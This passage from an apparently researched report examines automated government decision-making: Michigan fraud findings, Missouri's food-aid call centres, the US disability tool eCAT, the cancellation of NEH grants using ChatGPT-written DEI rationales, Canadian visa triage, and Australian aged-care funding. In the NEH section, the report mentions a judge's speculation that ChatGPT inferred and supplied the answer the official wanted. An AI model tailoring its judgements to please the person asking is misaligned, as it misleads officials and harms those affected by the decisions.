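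The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the person did not reply, the system could make a finding of fraud with no official involved. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the agency collected it by taking wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

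A mismatch between two sets of wage records cannot establish fraud, because fraud requires intent. Even if the person was overpaid, the cause might have been an honest mistake or an employer's late report. Robodebt's 10 per cent penalty depended on a weaker version of the same inference, because officials assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income.

The Michigan litigation also depended on timing. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the state argued that the claimants had sued too late, counting from the notices that declared them fraudsters. The Michigan Supreme Court counted from the date the state took their property, so two of the three named plaintiffs had filed in time. This is fairer to people who never saw a notice, but it dates the legal injury to the last step in the procedure, when a hearing can no longer prevent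 it. In 2022 the same court allowed the claimants to seek damages for the violation of due process, and the state later settled for US$20 million.

### Missouri's unreachable interview

Applicants for food aid in Missouri lost their chance to be heard even though there was no computed figure to dispute. The federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program requires an interview within 30 days of an application. Missouri had federal permission not to schedule these interviews, and told applicants to phone a call centre instead.

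Many applicants could not get through by phone. One plaintiff in the lawsuit *Holmes v. Knodell* dialled ten times in three days. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. (It also gives a figure of half of all applicants for one month in 2023, which would be many more people.) In May 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process, because applicants were losing benefits for missing an interview that the state had given them no reasonable chance to attend.

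The study used court exhibits with daily figures from four call centres, covering September 2021 to December 2023. Callers abandoned 57 or 58 per cent of calls at three of the centres and 2.5 per cent at the fourth.

Call centres often plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up won't call back, so impatient callers shorten the queue. But people who need food aid tend to call again, so abandoned calls add to later demand. The model by Daw and colleagues lets callers redial after a few hours or after about nine days. It also returns successful applicants to the queue every six months, when they have to renew.

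In this model, the number of people who give up permanently depends on how many new applicants the centre can take on after handling renewals. If staff can complete 100 successful interviews a day, and the average household needs two before it leaves the program, the centre can take on 50 new households a day. If 70 apply each day, 20 of them will eventually give up.

Under the model, one centre with 52 staff would need 194 to bring the average wait below a minute, whereas the standard formula, Erlang-A, gives 125. At another centre, both methods give 58. The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. Under the model, it would need only 50 more if it also halved the length of each call, or none if households had to renew only once a year.

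These staffing numbers are rough because the court data do not show who redialled, so the model had to be run under a range of assumptions. The model also cannot predict whether a particular applicant would get through within 30 days, which is what matters for the denial.

Daw and colleagues contrast the Missouri case with *Barry v. Lyon*, in which a state had added an unlawful automated match to its food-aid rules and could comply by removing it. Missouri has no such rule to remove, but it could stop denying applications over missed interviews when its own phone records show that the applicant tried to call. The applicant would still have to wait for food aid, but would not have to reapply.

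## US disability claims and humanities grants: records and reasons shaped by software

In the Missouri lawsuit, the state had counted the callers who hung up, so the judge could see how many there were. Courts reviewing official decisions generally depend on what the agency has kept. In the United States, they usually look only at the material the agency had before it and judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Lawyers call this review on the record. Whatever controls the contents of the record therefore limits what a court can review.

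At the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, mandatory software structures the explanation for each initial decision. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums, officials from another office used ChatGPT-generated reasons for cancelling grants.

### Reasons given at the time

The American rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds in the agency's own record. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), it added that judges should work from the existing record and, if the explanation is too thin, ask the agency to explain further. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses these cases to work out what a record of a decision has to contain. Under a third case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), an agency may later elaborate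 on a reason it has already given but may not add a new one, because the people challenging the decision would then have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

The rule assumes that the agency gave reasons. EU law requires EU institutions to state their reasons, and treats a missing or unclear statement as a defect even if the decision was right in substance. In Australia, if a statute requires written reasons, the official must set out the findings on important facts and refer to the evidence for them.

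Brandes also adopts the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's distinction between explaining how an authority reached a decision and giving its reasons. With a complete log of a computer program, an authority can explain how it reached a decision, but it still cannot give reasons if nobody had any.

### A tool that orders the disability test

Adults qualify for US disability benefits only if a severe and long-lasting impairment keeps them from both their past work and other substantial work. For the second part, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the agency considers the person's age, education and work experience. The regulations turn this test into five questions in a fixed order:

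1. Is the person working and earning more than a set amount?
2. Is the impairment severe?
3. Does it match a condition on the agency's list that is serious enough to qualify without further inquiry?
4. If it does not, can the person still do their past work?
5. If they cannot, could they do other work?

The examiners who make the first decision on a claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, an opinion article by the data scientist Talbert (2026), describes how the tool takes them through the five steps on a series of screens with required fields. It determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence and the options they see at each stage. It then compiles their answers into a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official explanation.

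With a fixed structure, an examiner cannot forget a step and a reviewer knows where to find each finding. But the structure can also hide why a fact is missing. Suppose Rosa Dekker, the cleaner from the earlier examples, lives in Ohio and applies after a back injury. She could do a desk job, but the pain would keep her at home two days a week. If the screen for step five had no place to enter absences, the explanation would not mention them. A later reader couldn't tell whether the examiner had disbelieved her, overlooked the point or had nowhere to record it.

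Talbert gives one documented example of such a restriction. The agency's Administrative Message 14056, accompanying eCAT version 9.0, described a change that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The medical-vocational rules are published guidelines that combine a claimant's physical capacity with their age, education and work experience. If a claimant fits a rule exactly, the rule directs the decision. Otherwise it serves only as a framework for the examiner's judgement.

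Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work and generally leads to a finding that they are not disabled. Blocking it as a direct ground therefore probably protected some claimants, such as people with a mental illness whose physical strength was never in question, from a hasty refusal. The agency changed how examiners could apply the regulation by changing the tool, without amending the regulation itself.

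### Does a software setting need public notice?

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish a proposed binding rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. Rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure are exempt. Talbert argues that a software setting can bind examiners as firmly as a written rule, and would apply the notice requirement to a tool that meets three conditions: officials have to use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, it limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and its output enters the record that courts review. Small interface changes would not require notice.

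The agency would probably answer that the setting is a matter of procedure because eCAT merely organises individual decisions. Talbert replies that the agency fixes the restriction in advance and examiners cannot adjust it for a particular claimant. The word "inadvertently" suggests a better answer for Rule 204.00. If examiners were misapplying the rule, the tool only made them follow a regulation the agency had already published. This answer would fail if the rule properly directed the result in some cases, because the setting would then have removed a lawful ground.

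The agency has used the formal route for other changes to the same test. The Social Security Administration's *Removing Inability To Communicate in English as an Education Category* (2020) abolished a category that examiners had used for more than 40 years when they considered a claimant's education. The agency first published a proposal, then explained in the final rule that changes in the national workforce had made the category a poor guide. If it had instead deleted the category from a menu in eCAT, examiners would still have stopped using it, but nobody outside the agency would have had a chance to comment.

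Talbert concedes that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people facing deportation, offers a stronger example. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk assessment program could make, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. The eCAT setting eliminated one way of reaching an outcome, not the outcome itself, and Talbert cites no comparable figure for its effect.

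The article may also overstate how far eCAT restricts the courts. After a refusal and a first internal review, a claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who makes a new decision on the claim and writes separate reasons. A federal court normally reviews the judge's decision. Dekker could tell the judge about her absences even if the examiner had no field for them. The tool matters most for people who give up after the first refusal, whose files no court will read.

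### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

Congress gave the chairperson of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) the power to award its grants, and the chairperson normally acts after expert panels, staff and a national council review an application. In March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived at NEH from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had any experience with grants. NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding.

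In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) describes how Fox then used ChatGPT to review the grants that NEH staff had marked as "not applicable." He gave it the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

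ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Between 1 and 3 April, more than 1,400 grantees received termination notices, which ended over $100 million in funding. DOGE staff had drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside NEH.

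The reasons in the notices differed from those in the spreadsheet. One version, dated 1 April, mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It cited the agency's new priorities and added that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken them.

ChatGPT seems to have affected the reasons given for ending grants more than the outcomes. Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a DEI label from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. Grants without the label had little protection, since DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years and put about 1,477 on its cancellation lists. Of those, 1,057 had the DEI label, and the other 420 or so ended because the previous administration had awarded them.

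### From 27 documents to 3,700

The government at first filed 27 documents as the administrative record, and none of them explained who had selected the grants or how. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, McMahon found that the grantees had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. In May 2026 the grantees won on their claim about DOGE's authority.

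Other evidence was lost because the officials had used Signal, a messaging app, which automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon refused to impose sanctions because the grantees had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep them out of the lawsuit. Luckily for the grantees, Fox had kept the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet of more than 1,100 rows. If he had saved only the final list of names, the court would have had much less to examine.

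### Whose classification was it?

The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT, because Fox had used it only to show how a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon attributed the answers to the government partly because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox had also copied the rationales word for word, and the government could not name a grant he had kept after disagreeing with the rationale for cancelling it. Under questioning, he defended some of the rationales, including the one for cancelling a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. The judge held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own "for constitutional purposes" when it adopts them in its official actions.

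The Australian tax office made a related argument in *Pintarich*, where it disowned a computer-generated letter because no officer had reached the conclusion in it. That argument would not have helped DOGE, because Fox had seen ChatGPT's answers and used them. AI-written reasons would be harder to attribute to an agency if it sent them out without any official having read them. A court could still rely on the agency's choice of tool and prompt, but it could not say that an official had knowingly adopted the answer.

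### What the ruling settled

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel based on their perceived connection to DEI or the Biden administration. McMahon also held that they violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as criteria. The third holding was that DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants.

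None of these holdings depends on AI. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox had read every application himself. He had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and those searches raised much the same constitutional problem without using ChatGPT.

The judge's comments on attribution are part of the reasoning because they answer one of the government's defences, but they concern only who is responsible for an output. The ruling does not forbid agencies to use language models or specify how carefully an official must check their output. The judge also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question what answer Fox wanted, but this was speculation and the result did not depend on it.

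The court did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal court can hear such claims in disputes over grants. Those claims concerned whether the agency had explained itself properly, so the ruling does not settle whether one sentence from ChatGPT can be an adequate reason.

The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* dates the ruling to 7 May 2026 and reports a permanent injunction against giving the cancellations any effect. Its summary still describes McDonald as cancelling the grants based on information from subordinates, which is the impression the signed notices gave. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the government must withdraw the notices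 but does not have to pay the money immediately.

The government normally has 60 days to appeal. The commentary *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), published on 2 July, a few days before that deadline, does not mention an appeal. If the government does appeal, it could again argue that the dispute belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims for money.

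### Missing reasons and borrowed reasons

Disability examiners using eCAT read the evidence and decide claims themselves, but only within the options the tool allows. If the tool excludes a lawful argument, the resulting explanation may still look complete, giving a judge no reason to suspect an omission. The grant spreadsheet, by contrast, contained a reason for every grant marked as DEI, but officials had taken many of those reasons from ChatGPT without considering whether they made sense.

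Reasons borrowed from a model are easier to detect than arguments missing from an eCAT explanation, at least while the borrowed reasons are as poor as these. A Dutch colonial house plainly has little to do with DEI. A better model with access to the full application might have written a persuasive paragraph about the same house, and the judge would then have had to look for other signs that nobody had thought about it. To find an argument missing from an eCAT explanation, a court would need to know which options the tool offered on the day of the decision, because the explanation itself does not show what was left out.

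Publishing eCAT's source code, as the Italian court ordered for the teacher transfer software, would help claimants, though a plain list of the blocked options would probably help them more. In the grants case, the court would have learned almost nothing from ChatGPT's code about whether Fox had considered the chatbot's answers.

### What the record would need

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, see its limits, repeat the decision and challenge it. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions, including what material the decision rested on, who or what decided, which rule applied and how, and where someone can object. If a decision cannot be repeated, for instance because it involved personal judgement, the record should say so. The same would apply to a decision by a language model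 that might answer the same prompt differently the next day.

These requirements are general, and Brandes does not claim that they satisfy any legal standard. In the two American cases, they would call for roughly these entries.

| Entry | Disability claim in eCAT | Grant reviewed with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The tool's version and the options it offered or blocked | The model's version and settings, and the full prompt |
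| Material | The medical and work evidence the examiner read | The description given to the model, and whether anyone read the application |
| Output | The explanation as the tool generated it, with any later edits | The model's answer before anyone changed it |
| Human judgement | Any argument the examiner wanted to enter but could not | The official's own view before seeing the answer, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it |

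The last row is the hardest to fill in honestly, because an official who has to give a reason for accepting each answer can paste "I agree with the assessment" a thousand times. A court can learn more from rejections, since an official who rejects some answers for specific reasons has evidently read them. In the grants case, the judge concluded that no real review had taken place partly because there were no rejections.

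Software can check only part of such a record. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a program that checks the format. The program caught all 51 versions in which Brandes had deleted a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes designed both the format and the defects, so the figures illustrate what such a check can miss but are weak evidence about real records. A further check can catch blank fields, but not a stock phrase or a false statement.

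Stock phrases are common. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's content, and a public database holds many of these statements. Brandes examined 25, each from a different platform, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes alone checked its grades. A stricter reading would raise the count from 18 to 24.

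We can establish whether a record is true only by checking it against something outside it, such as the original documents or a record the decision-maker does not control. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. In the grants case, the outside evidence came from McDonald's email and the officials' testimony.

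Ascher notes that officials rarely leave evidence of discrimination as explicit as Fox's prompt. A more careful official could phrase the question neutrally, or ask a model to write a respectable justification and save only the final text. Ascher recommends that agencies use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. Requiring the system to save every prompt automatically would support that review, because officials could not choose afterwards which prompts to keep.

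Even an automatic log may not show that officials wrote their reasons after deciding the outcome. Brandes proposes a check that flags any record written before the decision it describes or more than 24 hours after it. The check would not show that the rationales in Fox's spreadsheet came too late, because they predate the termination notices. But on 12 March 2025, the day DOGE first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants whose remaining money could "presumably be clawed back". Fox began asking ChatGPT about individual grants only after that. If the outcome was largely settled by then, the rationales were after-the-fact justifications even though they predate the notices, and a court would need the March emails to establish this.

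## Canada's visa triage: sorting applications before an officer sees them

In the humanities grants case, the judge could trace ChatGPT's influence because an official had saved its answers in a spreadsheet. People who apply for a Canadian visitor visa have no similar record to consult. Software sorts their applications into groups before an officer assesses them, and they generally don't learn which group they were in. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), considers this acceptable because the software cannot refuse anyone.

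### How the models sort applications

An officer deciding on a temporary resident visa, the formal name for a visitor visa, must establish that the applicant is both eligible and admissible. Eligibility largely means having enough money for the trip and being likely to leave Canada afterwards, while admissibility involves security and criminal checks. The models deal only with eligibility.

IRCC introduced its first models in 2018 to sort online applications from China and India, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. In January 2022, the department updated both models and added a third for all other countries.

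Rules written by experienced officers first pick out the complex cases. The Bellissimo Law Group explained in a brief to Parliament that the department removes these cases before the models sort the remaining applications into low, medium and high complexity. The models are decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an application, with each result determining which branch it follows. The department trains them on earlier applications and their outcomes.

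The department has disclosed little about the questions, but it confirms that the models use personal information from several sources. When it announced the third model, IRCC (2022) gave one example of a routine application, which was from someone approved to visit Canada within the past ten years.

The software can approve the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then checks admissibility, makes the final decision and can overturn the software's finding. Officers assess all other applications in full. As a check on the software, the department sends officers a percentage of the applications selected for automatic approval for full review, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

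The department also uses two tools that are separate from the sorting models. Chinook, an Excel-based tool, shows officers a condensed version of an applicant's information. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool looks for patterns in confirmed cases of misuse so that the department can select applications for further verification.

### The department's case

The department argues that sorting is only procedural. None of its tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. According to its impact assessment, officers do not know the sorting rules and receive no information about the software's analysis. They also learn in training that an application may deserve approval even if the software did not approve it. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a similar tool for visitor records, which let people extend their stay, and says officers still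 approve most of the applications the tool passes to them.

Canada's triage is much safer than Robodebt or the Michigan fraud system because the software can only make favourable findings. But sorting can still affect who gets a visa. Suppose Rosa Dekker and her brother need visas for a wedding in Toronto. They have similar jobs and equally small savings, but she visited Canada six years ago and he never has. The software approves her eligibility. An officer reads his application, finds his savings too small and refuses it.

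The officer's reason for refusing the brother is true, and a court might well accept it, but nobody examined his sister's savings. Her earlier visit may justify the difference in treatment, particularly if she went home on time. Even so, whoever designed the system decided how much that visit should count, and the brother's refusal letter won't mention that decision.

### Waiting, scrutiny and expectations

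The best evidence is the department's finding that the system makes the eligibility assessment of routine applications 87 per cent faster. This assessment is only one step, so the total wait may have shortened by much less, and the figure does not cover other applications.

Applicants outside the routine group could have benefited too. If an eligibility assessment used to take ten minutes and now takes 1.3, the department saves about 43 hours on 300 routine applications. Spread over 700 other applications, that would give officers almost four more minutes for each. But the department could also spend the time elsewhere, and its descriptions of the system do not include waiting times for each group.

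The system is designed to give some applications more scrutiny than others. Routine applicants can skip an officer's assessment of eligibility, and IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* describes how the original pilot for China sent more complex files for a more thorough review. The published material does not establish how much more closely officers look at those files, or whether they refuse more people as a result.

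The effect on officers' expectations is an inference. An officer who must assess eligibility can guess that the software did not approve it, even without seeing the application's group. The department presumably expects officers to notice, since it trains them not to treat the lack of automated approval as a reason for refusal. The department also acknowledged, in a government answer to Parliament reproduced on openparliament.ca (2024), that some of its systems flag potential risk factors for officers to investigate.

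Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a lawyer interviewed in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers start looking for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk. She points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. Such short reviews make her explanation plausible, but they don't measure bias. She also says she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

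Models trained on past decisions could also reproduce old biases. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one reason so few French-speaking Africans were approved for study permits, with approval rates as low as 27 per cent. Study permits are a different stream, and New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined the sorting system.

### What the assessors examined

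The department published an algorithmic impact assessment for the models in January 2022. This is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make or support decisions about people. The models scored level 2 of 4, or moderate impact, but the department rated their effect on people's rights and freedoms as little to none, partly because the software sorts applications and automates only positive findings.

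*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed the assessment and the accompanying peer review, and found that only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The department reported that it tests for bias and logs when officers override the software, but much of the supporting material is not public. The assessment considers gender but has little on nationality or wealth, and does not adequately cover the harm waiting can cause.

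The scoring can also understate risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for departments, tells them in its current guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, to select the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. The tool also deducts 15 per cent of a system's risk points if its mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum. With that deduction, a system that scores 90 of 169 possible risk points would drop from 53 per cent to 45 per cent, moving it from level 3, high impact, to level 2, where the requirements are lighter.

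The National Research Council, a federal research agency, wrote the peer review in 2018. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover all of the government's directive on automated decisions, which took effect a year after the review. The review also predates the third model by at least three years. It examined how the department trained and tested its models, work made difficult by the relatively small share of refusals among past decisions. The reviewers praised the documentation and supported retraining every three months. They also recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. The review did not evaluate how officers treat applications after sorting.

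To learn about applicants' experiences, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They used a program to group the posts by topic, then closely read the roughly 160 posts in the three groups specifically about visitor visas. One user asked about a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover and had declared C$1,500 for it. An officer had refused the visa because the friend's finances were insufficient. Another user was pregnant and wanted her parents to visit before the birth, but worried that a second refusal would hurt their future chances. Others compared waiting times or wondered whether an American visa would speed up their applications.

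The study concludes that the department's documents are much more useful to auditors than to applicants, who try to work out the criteria from one another's cases. It also finds that nationality and waiting matter far more to applicants than they do in the assessment.

This is good evidence that applicants are confused, but weak evidence about what the software does. The users did not know which group they were in, and people who get a visa easily have less reason to post. An officer can also write an unhelpful refusal without any software. The study did not observe officers, so it does not show whether sorting changes how they decide.

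### What the directive requires

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even if an official makes the final decision, so it avoids the dispute in Austria over whether a score counts as a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists sorting applications by complexity, using criteria set by a machine, as an example of what the directive covers.

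The immigration department reads the rules more narrowly. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that a tool does not need an assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision. The department says it assessed the sorting of visitor visa applications because the model that sorts them also approves eligibility. It has not assessed a program that sorts study permit applications using only rules written by officers. The guide excludes sorting by simple legal criteria such as age, but says that rules based on officers' experience and judgement can bring a program within the directive. The exemption for the study permit program therefore looks doubtful, unless the program dates from before April 2020 and has not changed significantly since.

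The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment, test and monitor the results, consult their lawyers and provide ways to challenge decisions. Other duties depend on the system's impact level. The 2023 version required notice to applicants and outside expert review from level 2 upwards. Departments also had to publish explanations of common results or, for higher-impact systems, explain each refusal individually to the person affected.

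The government amended the directive in June 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. An earlier draft, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. Such records would help show how officers respond to software, although overrides alone would not reveal influence that officers do not notice.

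The 2023 directive required a human to make the final decision only at levels 3 and 4, and Canada's immigration statute allows automated systems to make decisions. The department's promise that officers make every refusal therefore goes beyond what the directive required at level 2, and the department could presumably withdraw that promise. Applicants may also struggle to enforce the directive itself. Mabkhout notes in *Directive* that Canadian government directives lack truly binding legal status.

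### The Federal Court and Chinook

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator installation business in Canada, applied for a work permit in October 2021. An officer in Ankara refused it five months later, mainly because his business plan was unconvincing. Haghshenas argued that the delay and the use of Chinook, which he described as AI, made the procedure unfair.

In *Majid Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Brown of the Federal Court rejected both arguments. He found that an officer had made the decision, so it did not matter whether AI had assembled some of the input. The court had to decide from the record whether the refusal was reasonable. To hold otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance." He also held that work permit applicants have only limited procedural rights. Officers generally do not have to warn them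 of a likely refusal or discuss weaknesses in their applications, but may have to let them respond to doubts about their credibility.

This approach can catch a software error that affects the written reasons. If Chinook had left out the business plan and the officer had refused the permit for lack of one, the mistake would have been obvious. Sorting is harder to review because officers need not mention it in their reasons. The refusal of Dekker's brother could be reasonable on the record even if an officer would have approved the same application had it been sorted into another group.

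Other rulings have offered applicants little help with Chinook. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, a survey by immigration lawyers, discusses *Ocran* (2022), in which the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets or included them in the court record. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and did not decide whether the missing spreadsheets made the record deficient. *Kumar* (2024) involved objections similar to those in *Haghshenas*, and HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair* cites both cases to support the view that using such software is fair.

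*Mehrara* (2024) concerned refusals of study permits and visas. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants are entitled under the ruling to know "not much at all" about the use of such software.

All four cases were about Chinook, which the department says contains no AI and does not recommend decisions. They did not settle whether an applicant could challenge the sorting models, for instance with evidence that officers refuse similar applications more often in one group than in another.

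### What an applicant can learn and contest

Applicants can learn from public documents that the models exist and roughly what they do. After a refusal, they receive written reasons and can request the officer's notes or ask the department to reconsider. But according to Yameena Ansari, another lawyer interviewed by New Canadian Media, applicants have no formal way to challenge the group their application was sorted into, and the records contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role.

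Knowing only the group, "medium complexity", would not help Dekker's brother much. But if Dekker had visited Canada under her maiden name and the department failed to find the earlier visa, telling her "we found no previous visa" would let her correct the record and perhaps get a faster decision. Disclosing this would not make fraud much easier, because the department can check any claim of an earlier visa against its own files.

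Fully disclosing the rules could help some people tailor false applications. But Das and colleagues point out that if the rules are secret, applicants who guess at them may present their circumstances misleadingly, which creates more work for officers.

### A check on every refusal or a random check

A human officer makes every refusal, much as EU rules require staff to review every traveller flagged by passenger screening. This gives applicants someone who is accountable and can correct the software's assessment. But it offers little protection if the sorting makes officers more suspicious. It also does not help people who wait too long for a visa they eventually get.

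The department's existing sample covers applications the software was about to approve. IRCC's *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025) adds that employees continuously check whether the tools' results match those of a full human review. Such checks can show whether the software approves people it should not, but not whether sorting leads officers to refuse too many of the remaining applicants.

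A random check across all groups could show whether the routing itself affects refusals. Suppose the models place 2,000 applications in the high-complexity group. The department handles 1,600 as usual and mixes the other 400, chosen at random, with applications from the other groups. Officers assess the mixed applications without knowing their groups. If they refuse 40 per cent of the 1,600 and 30 per cent of the 400, the difference is very unlikely to be chance and would suggest that the normal routing causes about one additional refusal for every ten applications. If the department mixed in only 50, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

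To hide the groups, the department would have to stop automatically approving the routine applications in the mix, which would take up more of officers' time. It already sends some of these applications for full review, so it could start with them. The comparison would still not reveal a bias that officers apply equally to both sets, such as a prejudice against applicants from a particular country. It also would not correct individual refusals, so the department would still need an officer to consider each one.

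Canada already does random manual checks on some employment insurance claims that another sorting tool sets aside. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that tool, the checks cover claims for which the government expects no change in benefits.

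## Australian aged care and disability funding: people gather facts, software decides

In Australia's home-care program for older people, an assessor visits or phones the person and records their answers, and an algorithm then sets the level of funding. This reverses the order used in Canada, where software sorts visa applications and an officer then decides most of them. Since November 2025, Australian assessors have had no power to change the funding level the algorithm sets, even if they think it is clinically wrong. A 2026 Australian bill on disability insurance would allow software to make a wider range of decisions.

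### How an interview becomes a funding level

Support at Home, the home-care program, has eight classifications for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2026). Over a year, these budgets range from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

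The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests for use where relevant. The algorithm works in three stages, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. It identifies first what the person can do, then how well their needs are already being met, and finally any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two stages but omit the third, which consists of regression equations.

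HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the department insists the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. That description fits the first two stages well, but the third is closer to the Austrian jobseeker score, which also used regression.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has described the legal decision-maker in different ways. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 covers decisions on classification levels, which must follow the criteria in the Rules. In October 2025, officials wrote that "assessment delegates", the staff with authority to approve assessments, would make these decisions in practice. By December, the department's *Statement for the purpose of subsection 583(6) of the Aged Care Act* (2025) described classification for ongoing home support as automated, through arrangements made under the Act. A statutory basis for automation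 makes people less likely to face the problem in Pintarich of proving that a decision exists, but they still need to know whether anyone can change it.

### The override that assessors may not use

A departmental guide from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. But the government had decided to remove that power about a year earlier, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

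The assessment manual that took effect on 1 November 2025 allows staff to depart from the result only to recommend residential care or a short-term program, such as end-of-life care. If the algorithm produces level 5 for ongoing home support, the assessor has to accept level 5. The software still has an override function, which prompts users for a reason. But the department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and address improper ones when managing their contracts. In its view, section 81-10 of the Rules does not permit any ongoing classification other than the tool's result.

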